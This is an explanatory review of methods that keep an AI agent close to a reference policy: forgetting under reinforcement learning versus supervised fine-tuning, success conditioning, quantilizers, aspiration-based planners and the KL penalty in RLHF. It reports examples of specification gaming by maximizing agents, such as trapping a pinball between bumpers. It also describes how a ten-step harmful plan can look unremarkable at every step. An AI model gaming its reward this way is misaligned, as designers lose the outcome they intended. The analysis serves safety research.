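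The amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks that each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving performance on the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most severely in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

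Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's current outputs, which makes it "on-policy", and it pushes down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by testing all four combinations on the chemistry questions. The on-policy methods forgot less and stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence, whether or not they used wrong answers.

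### Even and odd digits

To study the cause more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat the training hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. Shown a 4, it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained the network both to do this task and to recognize clothing in photographs. They then trained it on digits alone and measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

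The reinforcement learner could answer with any digit of the correct parity. One set of supervised labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and a second set used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Labels like these force needless changes. If a network already divides its answers for even images equally among the five even digits, it is always right on those images, yet learning to answer only 0 moves it ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from where it began.

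Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting on clothing against KL(π0‖π), measured on the digit task, and found that all the methods followed a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71 in the language model experiments, and they attributed the lower value to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. Among the other predictors they tested on ParityMNIST, KL(π‖π0) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, and total variation reached 0.80. Measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

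To test whether the correlation arose simply because methods that forget more also happen to move further, Shenfeld and colleagues made a third set of supervised labels. They drew these "oracle" labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the base network, which is the filter described earlier. Supervised training on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had already undergone reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this small task, then, the training algorithm mattered only through the distribution the network learned.

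The theorem concerns KL(π‖π0), but the forgetting law uses KL(π0‖π). Either direction selects the same closest policy for a given success threshold, because both split in the same way, but their values can differ. For the closest policy in the parcel example, both are 1.76 nats at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.99, KL(π‖π0) is 2.22 and KL(π0‖π) is 3.82. As the probability of failure approaches zero, the first approaches 2.30 and the second grows without limit. A law based on KL(π0‖π) therefore can't apply literally to an agent that never fails at a task its reference sometimes failed.

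### Replications and objections

The difference from supervised fine-tuning also appears in other models. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The table gives the number of percentage points gained on the new task and the average number lost on the others. A negative loss is an improvement.

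| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

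These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that dropping the penalty caused no large decline.

KL has predicted forgetting less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π0‖π) and forgetting, so a straight line would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six trained models in each comparison. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning in Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct preserves more of the circuits behind the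 model's earlier abilities, but learning is slower. It also finds that KL between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

Chen and colleagues' results with a method they call Self-SFT most directly challenge the idea that the target distribution alone determines how much a model forgets. The starting model answers each question five times, a checker removes the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. For each question, these examples come from the starting model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. This is the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, and the oracle labels in ParityMNIST were chosen the same way. If the target alone determined forgetting, a model trained with Self-SFT should forget very little. But when the smallest Llama model learned Countdown this way, it lost 25.3 points on other tasks, while the same model lost none with GRPO.

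A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model did worse on the new task than with reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the questions worked much better, with little or no forgetting. For large networks, the way the network is trained toward a target seems to matter as well as the target itself. This may be because repeated training on a small, fixed set of answers teaches a network more about those answers than about the distribution they came from.

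Another objection is about where KL is measured. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in succession, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting, and GRPO's usual KL penalty did not prevent it and slowed the learning of new tasks. They argue that earlier experiments used tasks that were too familiar or too similar.

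A KL penalty normally compares the two policies on the new task's questions, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old ones. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in expected reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL(πold‖π) per token on the old task's questions. Here πold is the policy before the new training. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a D of 0.0002 nats, expected reward can change by at most 0.1. No such guarantee follows from a small KL on the new task unless the two tasks are similar. This fits a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning began to forget as the new behaviour moved further from anything the starting policy did.

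*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learn a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the combination of on-policy training, a large pretrained model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Removing any one of the three brought back catastrophic forgetting.

Theory has not yet explained why reinforcement learning rewarded only for a new task should preserve any old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, model a policy as a mixture of old and new behaviour. They prove that supervised training on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while their version of reinforcement learning retains it. But the target of that reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the result doesn't cover a reward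 for the new task alone.

### What imitation of one's own successes optimizes

Self-SFT is an instance of a widely used technique in which one records many episodes, keeps the successful ones, and imitates their actions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls this technique success conditioning and works out what it would do if the imitation were perfect.

In a given situation, let V be the probability that the reference eventually succeeds. Let Q(a) be that probability if it takes action a now and then continues as usual. By Bayes' rule, the share of successful episodes in which the reference took action a gives the new policy:

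π+(a) = π0(a) × Q(a) / V

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely as before. If the outcome of every action is certain, Q(a) is 0 or 1, and the update filters out the actions that fail while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest.

Russo proves that π+ solves a version of the budget form called a trust-region problem, which maximizes an estimate of improvement that is accurate near the reference while limiting how far the agent may move from it. The limit is on the chi-squared divergence, and the data determine its size through a quantity Russo calls action-influence. Action-influence is the variance of Q(a) under the reference's choices, divided by V², and it measures how much the reference's choice of action affects its chance of success.

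In every situation, the action-influence equals both the chi-squared divergence of π+ from π0 and the relative gain in success from choosing only the next action by π+. Since π+(a)/π0(a) is Q(a)/V, the chi-squared divergence is the average of (Q(a)/V − 1)² under π0, which is the action-influence. Choosing the next action by π+ gives a success probability of Σ π0(a) Q(a)²/V, which equals V + Var(Q(a))/V, with the variance taken under π0. Dividing the gain, Var(Q(a))/V, by V gives the action-influence. If the agent keeps using π+ for the rest of the episode, its relative gain is at least this large.

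Russo illustrates the identity with a choice between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The reference policy picks each arm half the time and succeeds with probability 0.5. Success conditioning changes the probabilities of picking the arms to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005.

- The action-influence is 0.005² / 0.5² = 0.0001.
- The chi-squared divergence is 0.005²/0.5 + 0.005²/0.5 = 0.0001.
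- The relative gain is 0.00005 / 0.5 = 0.0001.

Always choosing the better arm would achieve 0.505, so one round closes only 1 percent of the gap. The identity makes this failure easy to detect, because a developer can compare the two policies on recorded episodes, and if they hardly differ, the gain is small too.

When success conditioning is repeated, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. An agent that must succeed with probability 0.504 has to choose the better arm 90 percent of the time, which takes 110 rounds. Russo shows that REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, is success conditioning with the reference reset to the current policy after every small step. Each step's limit therefore applies to distance from the latest policy, and the steps can add up to a large departure from the original one.

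One round of success conditioning can move a policy a long way. Russo calls the method conservative, in the sense that it never moves the policy further than the improvement justifies. For the parcel robot, the action-influence is (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9, so one round raises its success rate tenfold and also raises its rate of crossing the flower bed.

### How far a rare action can rise

If the budget for distance from the reference policy is fixed in advance, the choice of distance measure strongly affects how probable the agent can make rare actions. Suppose the reference takes some action with probability δ. Russo proves that as δ shrinks, the highest probability the agent can give that action falls in proportion to √δ under a chi-squared budget, but only in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ) under a budget on KL(π‖π0).

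The table shows the maximum for budgets of 0.2 in chi-squared and 0.1 nats in KL. For small changes to the probabilities of common actions, chi-squared is about twice KL, so the two budgets allow roughly equal changes. The last column uses KL(π0‖π), the direction that the reinforcement learning method TRPO limits at each update.

| Probability under the reference | Chi-squared at most 0.2 | KL(π‖π0) at most 0.1 | KL(π0‖π) at most 0.1 |
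|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

An agent can make a one-in-a-million action nearly twelve thousand times as likely under the limit on KL(π‖π0), and about 450 times as likely under the chi-squared limit. A limit on KL(π0‖π) hardly protects against new actions, since an action the reference never takes can still reach a probability of 9.5 percent. It mainly stops the agent from abandoning what the reference does, which may be why KL(π0‖π) is a natural measure of forgetting. Chi-squared is the safest of the three for a designer worried about strange new actions.

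### Luck in the successful episodes

Success conditioning keeps only successful episodes, but in the two-armed example, the agent that imitates them succeeds just 50.005 percent of the time. This is because the recorded successes depended on both choices and luck, and the agent can copy only the choices.

An agent that imitates perfectly doesn't overrate actions that succeed by luck, provided that success is what the designer cares about. Q(a) averages over everything the environment might do, so an action that works one time in ten gets a tenth of the weight of one that always works. Russo proves that π+ never lowers the probability of success in any situation. This distinguishes it from the over-optimistic method that Levine criticized.

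Imperfect imitation is more vulnerable. Suppose the parcel robot meets a red light on half of its trips, but gives up so often at red lights that they appear in only a tenth of its successful deliveries. An agent trained on those deliveries gets little practice with red lights but meets them on about half of its own trips. This is a fivefold mismatch, and Russo's bound on the loss from imperfect imitation grows with the square root of the mismatch, so the bound more than doubles. The mismatch disappears when a language model writes text, because each word it chooses is added to the text so far and the environment adds no luck.

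### High thresholds and volatile actions

Many tasks have graded rewards, such as profit or speed, which developers often convert to success or failure by choosing a cut-off. This can strengthen the training signal or distort it. Russo shows that the gain in true reward, compared with a faithful conversion, depends on how strongly the chosen success criterion separates the actions and how well its ranking of them correlates with the true ranking.

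His example has 100 arms that the reference picks equally often. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, but their individual rewards tend to lie near 0 or 1. The last arm reliably gives a reward of around 0.9. Moderately high cut-offs favour the reliable arm, while very high ones favour the volatile arms, which produce extreme rewards more often. The table uses a simplified version in which all 99 volatile arms follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5.

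| Reward that counts as success | A volatile arm succeeds | The reliable arm succeeds | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 0.512 |
| Above 0.99 | 6.4% | 1.5% | 0.501 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 0.504. Training with a faithful conversion of rewards into successes, in which a reward of 0.9 counts as a success nine times in ten, raises the average to 0.507. The cut-off at 0.8 raises it further, but the cut-off at 0.99 leaves it lower than before training.

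A designer can make a bounded goal with graded rewards more demanding by raising the reward that counts as success or the probability p of reaching it, but these push the agent in opposite directions. To exceed a reward of 0.8 with probability 0.9, the agent must choose the reliable arm about 97 percent of the time, whereas to exceed 0.99 with probability 0.06, it must choose volatile arms at least 92 percent of the time. A designer who wants dependable behaviour should therefore ask for a modest reward with high probability.

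### Old skills and safety

In the forgetting experiments, staying close to the earlier model preserved mostly skills: answering general questions, writing programs, following instructions, and opening drawers. Chen and colleagues also tested two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safety training. But they averaged the results with those for other tasks, so the small losses don't show how much safety itself changed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures safety and helpfulness separately after further fine-tuning, and finds that both decline as the KL per token from the earlier model grows.

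Safety training seems to survive, like any other learned behaviour, because the model stays close to its starting policy. A starting model that assists with dangerous requests would therefore keep doing so. Tests of old tasks also can't detect whether an agent does its new task in a harmful way. For example, a robot that had learned to deliver parcels by crossing a flower bed could still open every drawer in a test of its earlier skills.

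## Quantilizers and aspiration-based planners

Conditioning on success makes every successful behaviour of the reference policy more common, including harmful ones. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent, the quantilizer, to limit that increase. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best few percent of a distribution that its designers trust. That distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

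### The algorithm

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. The trusted distribution is the reference policy π0, and the designer chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the reference's probabilities, until the total reaches q.
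3. Choose at random among the actions covered, giving each its reference probability divided by q. The last action gets only the probability still left over.

The quantilizer copies the reference when q = 1. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose only the best action the reference ever takes.

### A limit on costs nobody listed

Suppose each action has a cost c(a), never negative, that the designers left out of the utility function. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, so

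expected cost = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a)

The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the limit holds for harms nobody thought of. If the reference causes an accident once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The whole cost might fall on a single action, so a policy that guarantees at most 1/q times the reference's cost, whatever the cost turns out to be, can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out.

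The quantilizer therefore solves the budget form of the problem, with distance measured by the largest factor by which any action's probability rises. This measure is much stricter than KL. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln(1/q) nats, but a policy within that limit can still raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million accident can become under each limit.

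| Fraction q | Accident under a quantilizer, at most | KL budget of ln(1/q) | Accident under that KL budget, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 nats | 38% |

An agent can get the same guarantee by drawing n actions from the reference and taking the best. The chance that it takes a given action is at most n times that action's probability under the reference, because the action must appear among the n draws. With n = 100, the chosen action ranks on average at the 99th percentile of the reference's actions, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages the 99.5th.

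This makes a quantilizer easy to imitate by sampling, provided the agent can judge actions before taking them. Directly training a network to behave like one is harder, because the cap must hold even for actions too rare to appear in training. In a comment on the research organization Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who worked on a related proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

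### Hidden benefits

The guarantee assumes that anything the designers left out of the utility function can only make things worse. Carey studies what happens without that assumption. Suppose people leaving a workshop turn off the gas 99 times in 100, and the utility function rewards only a quick departure. If turning off the gas takes time, the fastest 1% of departures may be exactly those in which the gas stays on, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would never turn it off.

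The original guarantee covers this case if the designer treats a missing benefit as a cost, which requires an upper limit on how large hidden benefits can be. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee then holds, and that it weakens further as the limit rises. If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

A quantilizer is also the wrong choice if hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not. It drops the reference's lowest-ranked actions, which may be the ones with large hidden benefits, and all the actions it keeps could incur the maximum loss. A maximizer risks the same loss and gets more utility, so the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating the reference.

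Carey also compares quantilizers with agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of utility and resemblance to the demonstrations. Such an agent may always take an action that is rare in the demonstrations. If that action does serious hidden harm, the weighted sum offers no protection, because the agent has raised the action's probability to 1.

### Success as the utility

Suppose that utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that each action's outcome is deterministic. The successful actions then make up the top fraction s of the reference distribution, where s is the base success rate. A quantilizer with q = s keeps all of these actions and their relative probabilities, so it is equivalent to the filter that restricts a language model to correct answers.

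A larger q includes some failures, and the quantilizer then succeeds with probability s/q. To meet a success threshold p, the designer sets q = s/p. For the parcel robot, with s = 0.1 and p = 0.9, q is one ninth, and the robot behaves exactly like the closest policy in KL. If the reference had several ways of failing, they would tie for last place, and the quantilizer could divide its probability of failure among them in various ways, one of which gives the closest policy in KL.

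Minimizing KL divergence from the reference policy, subject to a success threshold p, guarantees that the agent's expected unlisted costs are at most p/s times the reference's, where s is the reference's probability of success. No policy that meets the threshold can have a better guarantee. If an agent makes no action more than t times as likely as the reference does, its probability of success is at most t times s, so t must be at least p/s.

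Setting q below s doesn't make success more likely and can do harm. All deliveries have the same utility, and Carey's definition ranks ties arbitrarily. With q = 0.01, a robot that happened to rank the flower bed above the path would cross the bed every time.

The best amount of selection depends on whether s is larger than k, the reference's average hidden cost per action, measured in units where a success is worth 1. For any q from s to 1, the guaranteed performance is (s − k)/q. If k is smaller than s, the guarantee is best at q = s, because lowering q further increases the possible hidden cost without making success more likely. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.001, the guarantee is 0.99 at q = 0.1 but only 0.90 at q = 0.01. If k is larger than s, selecting for success makes the guarantee worse, so the agent does better to copy the reference.

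### Many choices in a row

The factor 1/q applies to one choice, and over repeated choices the factors can multiply. This is why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a problem MIRI notes. An agent that makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10^10 (ten billion) times as likely as it is under the reference.

Suppose a harmful plan needs ten steps, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.063, so it completes the plan about once in a trillion episodes. If every step ranks in the top tenth, the quantilizer takes each with probability 0.63. Its behaviour does not look unusual at any single step, but it completes the plan about once in a hundred episodes.

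If each choice carries its own separate risk, and earlier choices don't affect later situations, the total expected cost is a sum of ten terms that each rise at most tenfold, so the total also rises at most tenfold. The factor of ten billion applies to harms that require a particular combination of all ten choices, as an elaborate plan would.

One remedy is to make each choice less selective. The product of the 1/q factors over ten choices stays at or below ten if q is at least about 0.79 for each choice, which lets the agent discard only about the worst fifth of its options. Another remedy is to quantilize once over complete plans, as Carey does in his experiments, where an action is a policy for the whole episode. The factor then stays at 1/q, but someone has to supply a trusted distribution over complete plans and predict how each plan would turn out.

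Risk also accumulates over a long deployment. An agent with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident on each task has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one accident in a thousand tasks.

### Unusual tasks

The main objection to quantilizers is that an unusual task may need unusual actions. MIRI's example is an AI system that must cure cancer. A quantilizer is less likely to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease if that action is rare under the reference distribution, but people's ordinary actions don't cure cancer either. If only one research plan in a billion would work, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find such plans reliably, and its guarantee then allows harms up to a billion times as common as under the reference distribution.

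Now s is so small that k must be below a billionth of the value of a cure. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer rules out anything that matters.

One reply is to use quantilizers only for tasks that need modest selection. Taylor's title describes them as an alternative "for limited optimization", and there are many tasks that a person completes one time in ten or one in a hundred. Taylor also proposed targeted-impact quantilization, in which the agent must have low impact in a domain the designer specifies but may have a larger impact elsewhere. This could bring more benefit without a proportional increase in harm, but only if the designer knows which domain needs protection.

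An agent that breaks an unusual task into ordinary steps still runs into the compounding problem if it selects strongly at each step. People achieve remarkable things through long series of ordinary actions, but dangerous plans also consist of ordinary steps.

Another objection is that an agent that only has to do well enough might build a second agent that maximizes, since maximizing is a very effective way to do well enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted reference distribution. If one in a million plans drawn from the reference involves building a maximizer, then at most one in ten thousand plans chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. The protection is weaker if the reference is learned from people whose job is building AI agents.

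### Where a trusted distribution could come from

The most direct proposal is to use human actions as the reference policy. People's accident rates are at least partly known, and their habits reflect many concerns that nobody writes into a utility function. But records of human behaviour cover mostly ordinary situations, and for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the human accident rate must be a hundred times lower than the rate the designer can tolerate.

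A language model could supply many human-like plans. A designer might prompt it to describe how a careful expert would do a task, then pick one of the best answers. But the model may sometimes write like a careless or malicious person, and learning to imitate people introduces further errors. Strong selection may favour these rare bad answers if they score well.

The designer could instead construct the distribution from a measure of impact, giving lower probability to actions that would change the world more. This doesn't depend on human data, but random low-impact actions rarely accomplish anything, so s would be small and the factor p/s large. The designer would also have to get the measure of impact right, although quantilizers were meant to make such specifications less critical.

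A distribution of actions is hard to test for very rare accidents, whatever its source. To be 95 percent confident that accidents happen less than once in a million actions, a tester must observe about three million actions without an accident. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

### Quantilizers that learned from people playing games

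Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the one-legged hopping robot and 380 for pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the given score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the given score.

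| Task | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, similar at larger q |
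| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it clearly outperformed imitation only in Hopper. There is no theoretical guarantee for Hopper, because the hidden part of the reward has no upper limit. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, and there a smaller q didn't even clearly raise the given score.

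Small samples may explain some of this, since the best hundredth of 380 pinball games is only about four games for a network to learn from. Carey also points out that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution, while the trained networks only approximate it from a limited number of demonstrations. The range of q values is also unclear, because the methods description gives 0.125 as the smallest, while the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

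### Passing an aspiration from step to step

A quantilizer still has a utility function for which higher values are better. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig and hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents without one. These agents instead receive aspirations, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, an agent that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the approach as largely complementary to quantilization.

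The planner that Dima and colleagues developed in this project must track an aspiration through a series of actions with partly random results. In the simplest case, the goal is one expected total. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver five parcels a day on average and can choose among three rounds in the morning.

| Morning round | Parcels in the morning | Possible parcels in the afternoon | Possible expected total |
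|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| By van | 4 | 0 to 4 on clear roads, 0 to 2 on busy ones | 4 to 7 |
| By truck | 6 | 0 to 3 | 6 to 9 |

Clear and busy roads are equally likely after the van round. The planner computes the last column by working backwards from the end of the day. It then gives each round the aspiration closest to 5 that the round can achieve, which is 4 on foot, 5 by van and 6 by truck.

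Next, the planner picks two actions, one with an aspiration of at most 5 and one with an aspiration of at least 5, and randomizes between them so that the average aspiration is 5. If it picks the foot and truck rounds, it chooses between them with a fair coin toss. After the foot round, the robot must deliver three more parcels in the afternoon, which is the most it can deliver. After the truck round, it must deliver none.

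If the planner picks the van round, it doesn't need a coin, because an aspiration of 5 is within reach, a third of the way from 4 to 7. Once the robot knows the state of the roads, it aims a third of the way up the remaining range, which means an average of 1.33 more parcels on clear roads and 0.67 on busy ones. These average to 1, so with the four parcels from the morning the expected total is again 5.

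Each step preserves the expected total, so if the robot's model of the world is correct, the whole plan achieves that total exactly. Dima and colleagues extend the method to ranges and to several quantities at once. For d quantities, the planner computes d + 1 extreme policies that mark out what the robot can achieve. Dima and colleagues call these "reference policies", but the policies serve a different purpose from π0, which the researchers call the default policy. The planner then chooses any available action, adds others that counteract it, and makes the first action as likely as the aspiration allows.

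The planner's guarantee differs in kind from Taylor's. It ensures that the agent meets its goal but doesn't limit harms that the goal leaves out.

### Criteria for the free choices

Many plans give the robot an expected total of 5 parcels. It could even toss a coin each morning to decide whether to deliver one parcel or nine. Secondary criteria are meant to steer the planner towards sensible plans. The SatisfIA project's software, which extends an existing toolkit for simulated agents, offers several such criteria, including the variance of the total, "messing potential", the randomness of the agent's behaviour, KL divergence from a reference policy, and "power".

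Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the dangers of optimization. Their planner instead draws its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−w g(a)), where g(a) is a weighted sum of the criteria and w sets how strongly they count. They also suggest that randomness itself improves safety, because a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

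For KL divergence, the planner needs the agent's own probability of taking an action, which isn't settled yet when the planner draws the candidates. Dima and colleagues use a fixed estimate instead. When only one choice remains, this estimate cancels out, and the planner draws candidates in proportion to π0(a)^w. At w = 1, it draws them from the default policy.

The parcel robot shows the effect when its aspiration is a delivery probability of exactly 0.9, KL is the only criterion, and w = 1. The planner mixes waiting with delivering so that the robot delivers nine times in ten, and the path remains nine times as likely as the flower bed. This is again the closest policy to the reference that meets the aspiration, and it crosses the bed in 9 percent of episodes. At w = 2 the path becomes 81 times as likely as the bed, and crossings fall to 1.1 percent. Oddly, giving KL more weight moves the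 robot slightly further from the reference, from 1.76 to 1.82 nats, because the planner uses a fixed estimate instead of the agent's actual probabilities.

### What closeness misses

A criterion based on closeness to a default policy permits whatever that policy does often, so a criterion that penalises variance is useful when the default policy is erratic. If the people whose behaviour supplied the policy deliver one parcel on some days and nine on others, an agent that stays close to it will do the same. An agent that penalises variance will prefer the van round, because the total then stays near five.

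Dima and colleagues define disordering potential as the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Formally, it is the entropy of the future sequence of states under the policy that makes this entropy largest. The planner can compute it backwards from the end of the episode:

H(state) = ln Σ exp(H(state, action))

The sum runs over the available actions, and H(state, action) is the expected unpredictability of the next state plus the expected value of H in that state. If each action has only one possible result, H is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can still bring about.

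Suppose a cleaning robot can cross a building by a corridor or through a control room. In the corridor it makes three choices between two actions, so it has eight possible futures and its disordering potential, H, is 2.1 nats. In the control room it faces three panels of ten buttons, so it has a thousand possible futures and H is 6.9 nats. If human cleaners always walk through the control room, penalising KL divergence from their behaviour favours that route. Penalising disordering potential favours the corridor, because a malfunction in the control room could have a much wider range of effects.

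However, disordering potential measures how many futures are open, not how bad they are. Loose papers in a room can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, while a switch that cuts power to a hospital adds only one more future. The value also depends on how finely the world model distinguishes states.

Dima and colleagues describe disordering potential as loosely related to power-seeking. A separate measure of power would matter most when the default policy is learned from people. People given a long and difficult task often start by gathering money, allies and access, so an agent that acquired influence could still be close to that policy.

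None of these criteria would protect the flower bed, because crossing it is predictable, gives the robot no new options and delivers the parcel just as reliably. Only the criterion of closeness to the reference penalizes crossing it. The criteria therefore complement each other, although adding them together means a good result on one can offset a bad result on another.

Dima and colleagues also distinguish myopic criteria, which use only quantities available at the current step, from farsighted ones, which take the agent's later behaviour into account. Suppose a robot must deliver twelve parcels in four days and can deliver at most four a day. A myopic preference for light work leads it to rest on the first day and then work at its limit for three. A farsighted preference for avoiding extreme days leads it to deliver three parcels every day.

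### Tests of the planner

In their experiments, Dima and colleagues measured the planner's speed by counting how many attempts it needed to find suitable extreme policies in randomly generated environments with two actions and two possible results per step. The number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities in the goal, but they could not prove that this holds in general. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that an agent can learn the necessary values by reinforcement learning when the goal concerns one quantity.

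These experiments show that the planner is practical, but they don't test whether any of the criteria make an agent safer. SatisfIA lists simulations in gridworlds (small grid-based test environments) among its methods. A useful experiment would give the same aspiration to agents that differ only in their criteria and count the side effects each agent causes. Researchers could start from the planner's published code, *Code for ADT2024 paper* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2024).

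## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

Quantilizers and aspiration-based planners limit how hard an agent pursues its goal, but developers of chat assistants usually set no such limit. They train the model to maximize a reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from a reference policy, which is the weighted form of the problem.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference policy is often the model produced by earlier supervised training on example answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the language model near the kinds of text that the reward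 model was trained to score.

### Reward as evidence

If r(y) is the score of an answer y, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where the average is over answers drawn from π. The best policy has the form given earlier for language models, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π0(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

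J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves the same identity and warns in the heading that the penalty creates a finite target, "not a correct one".

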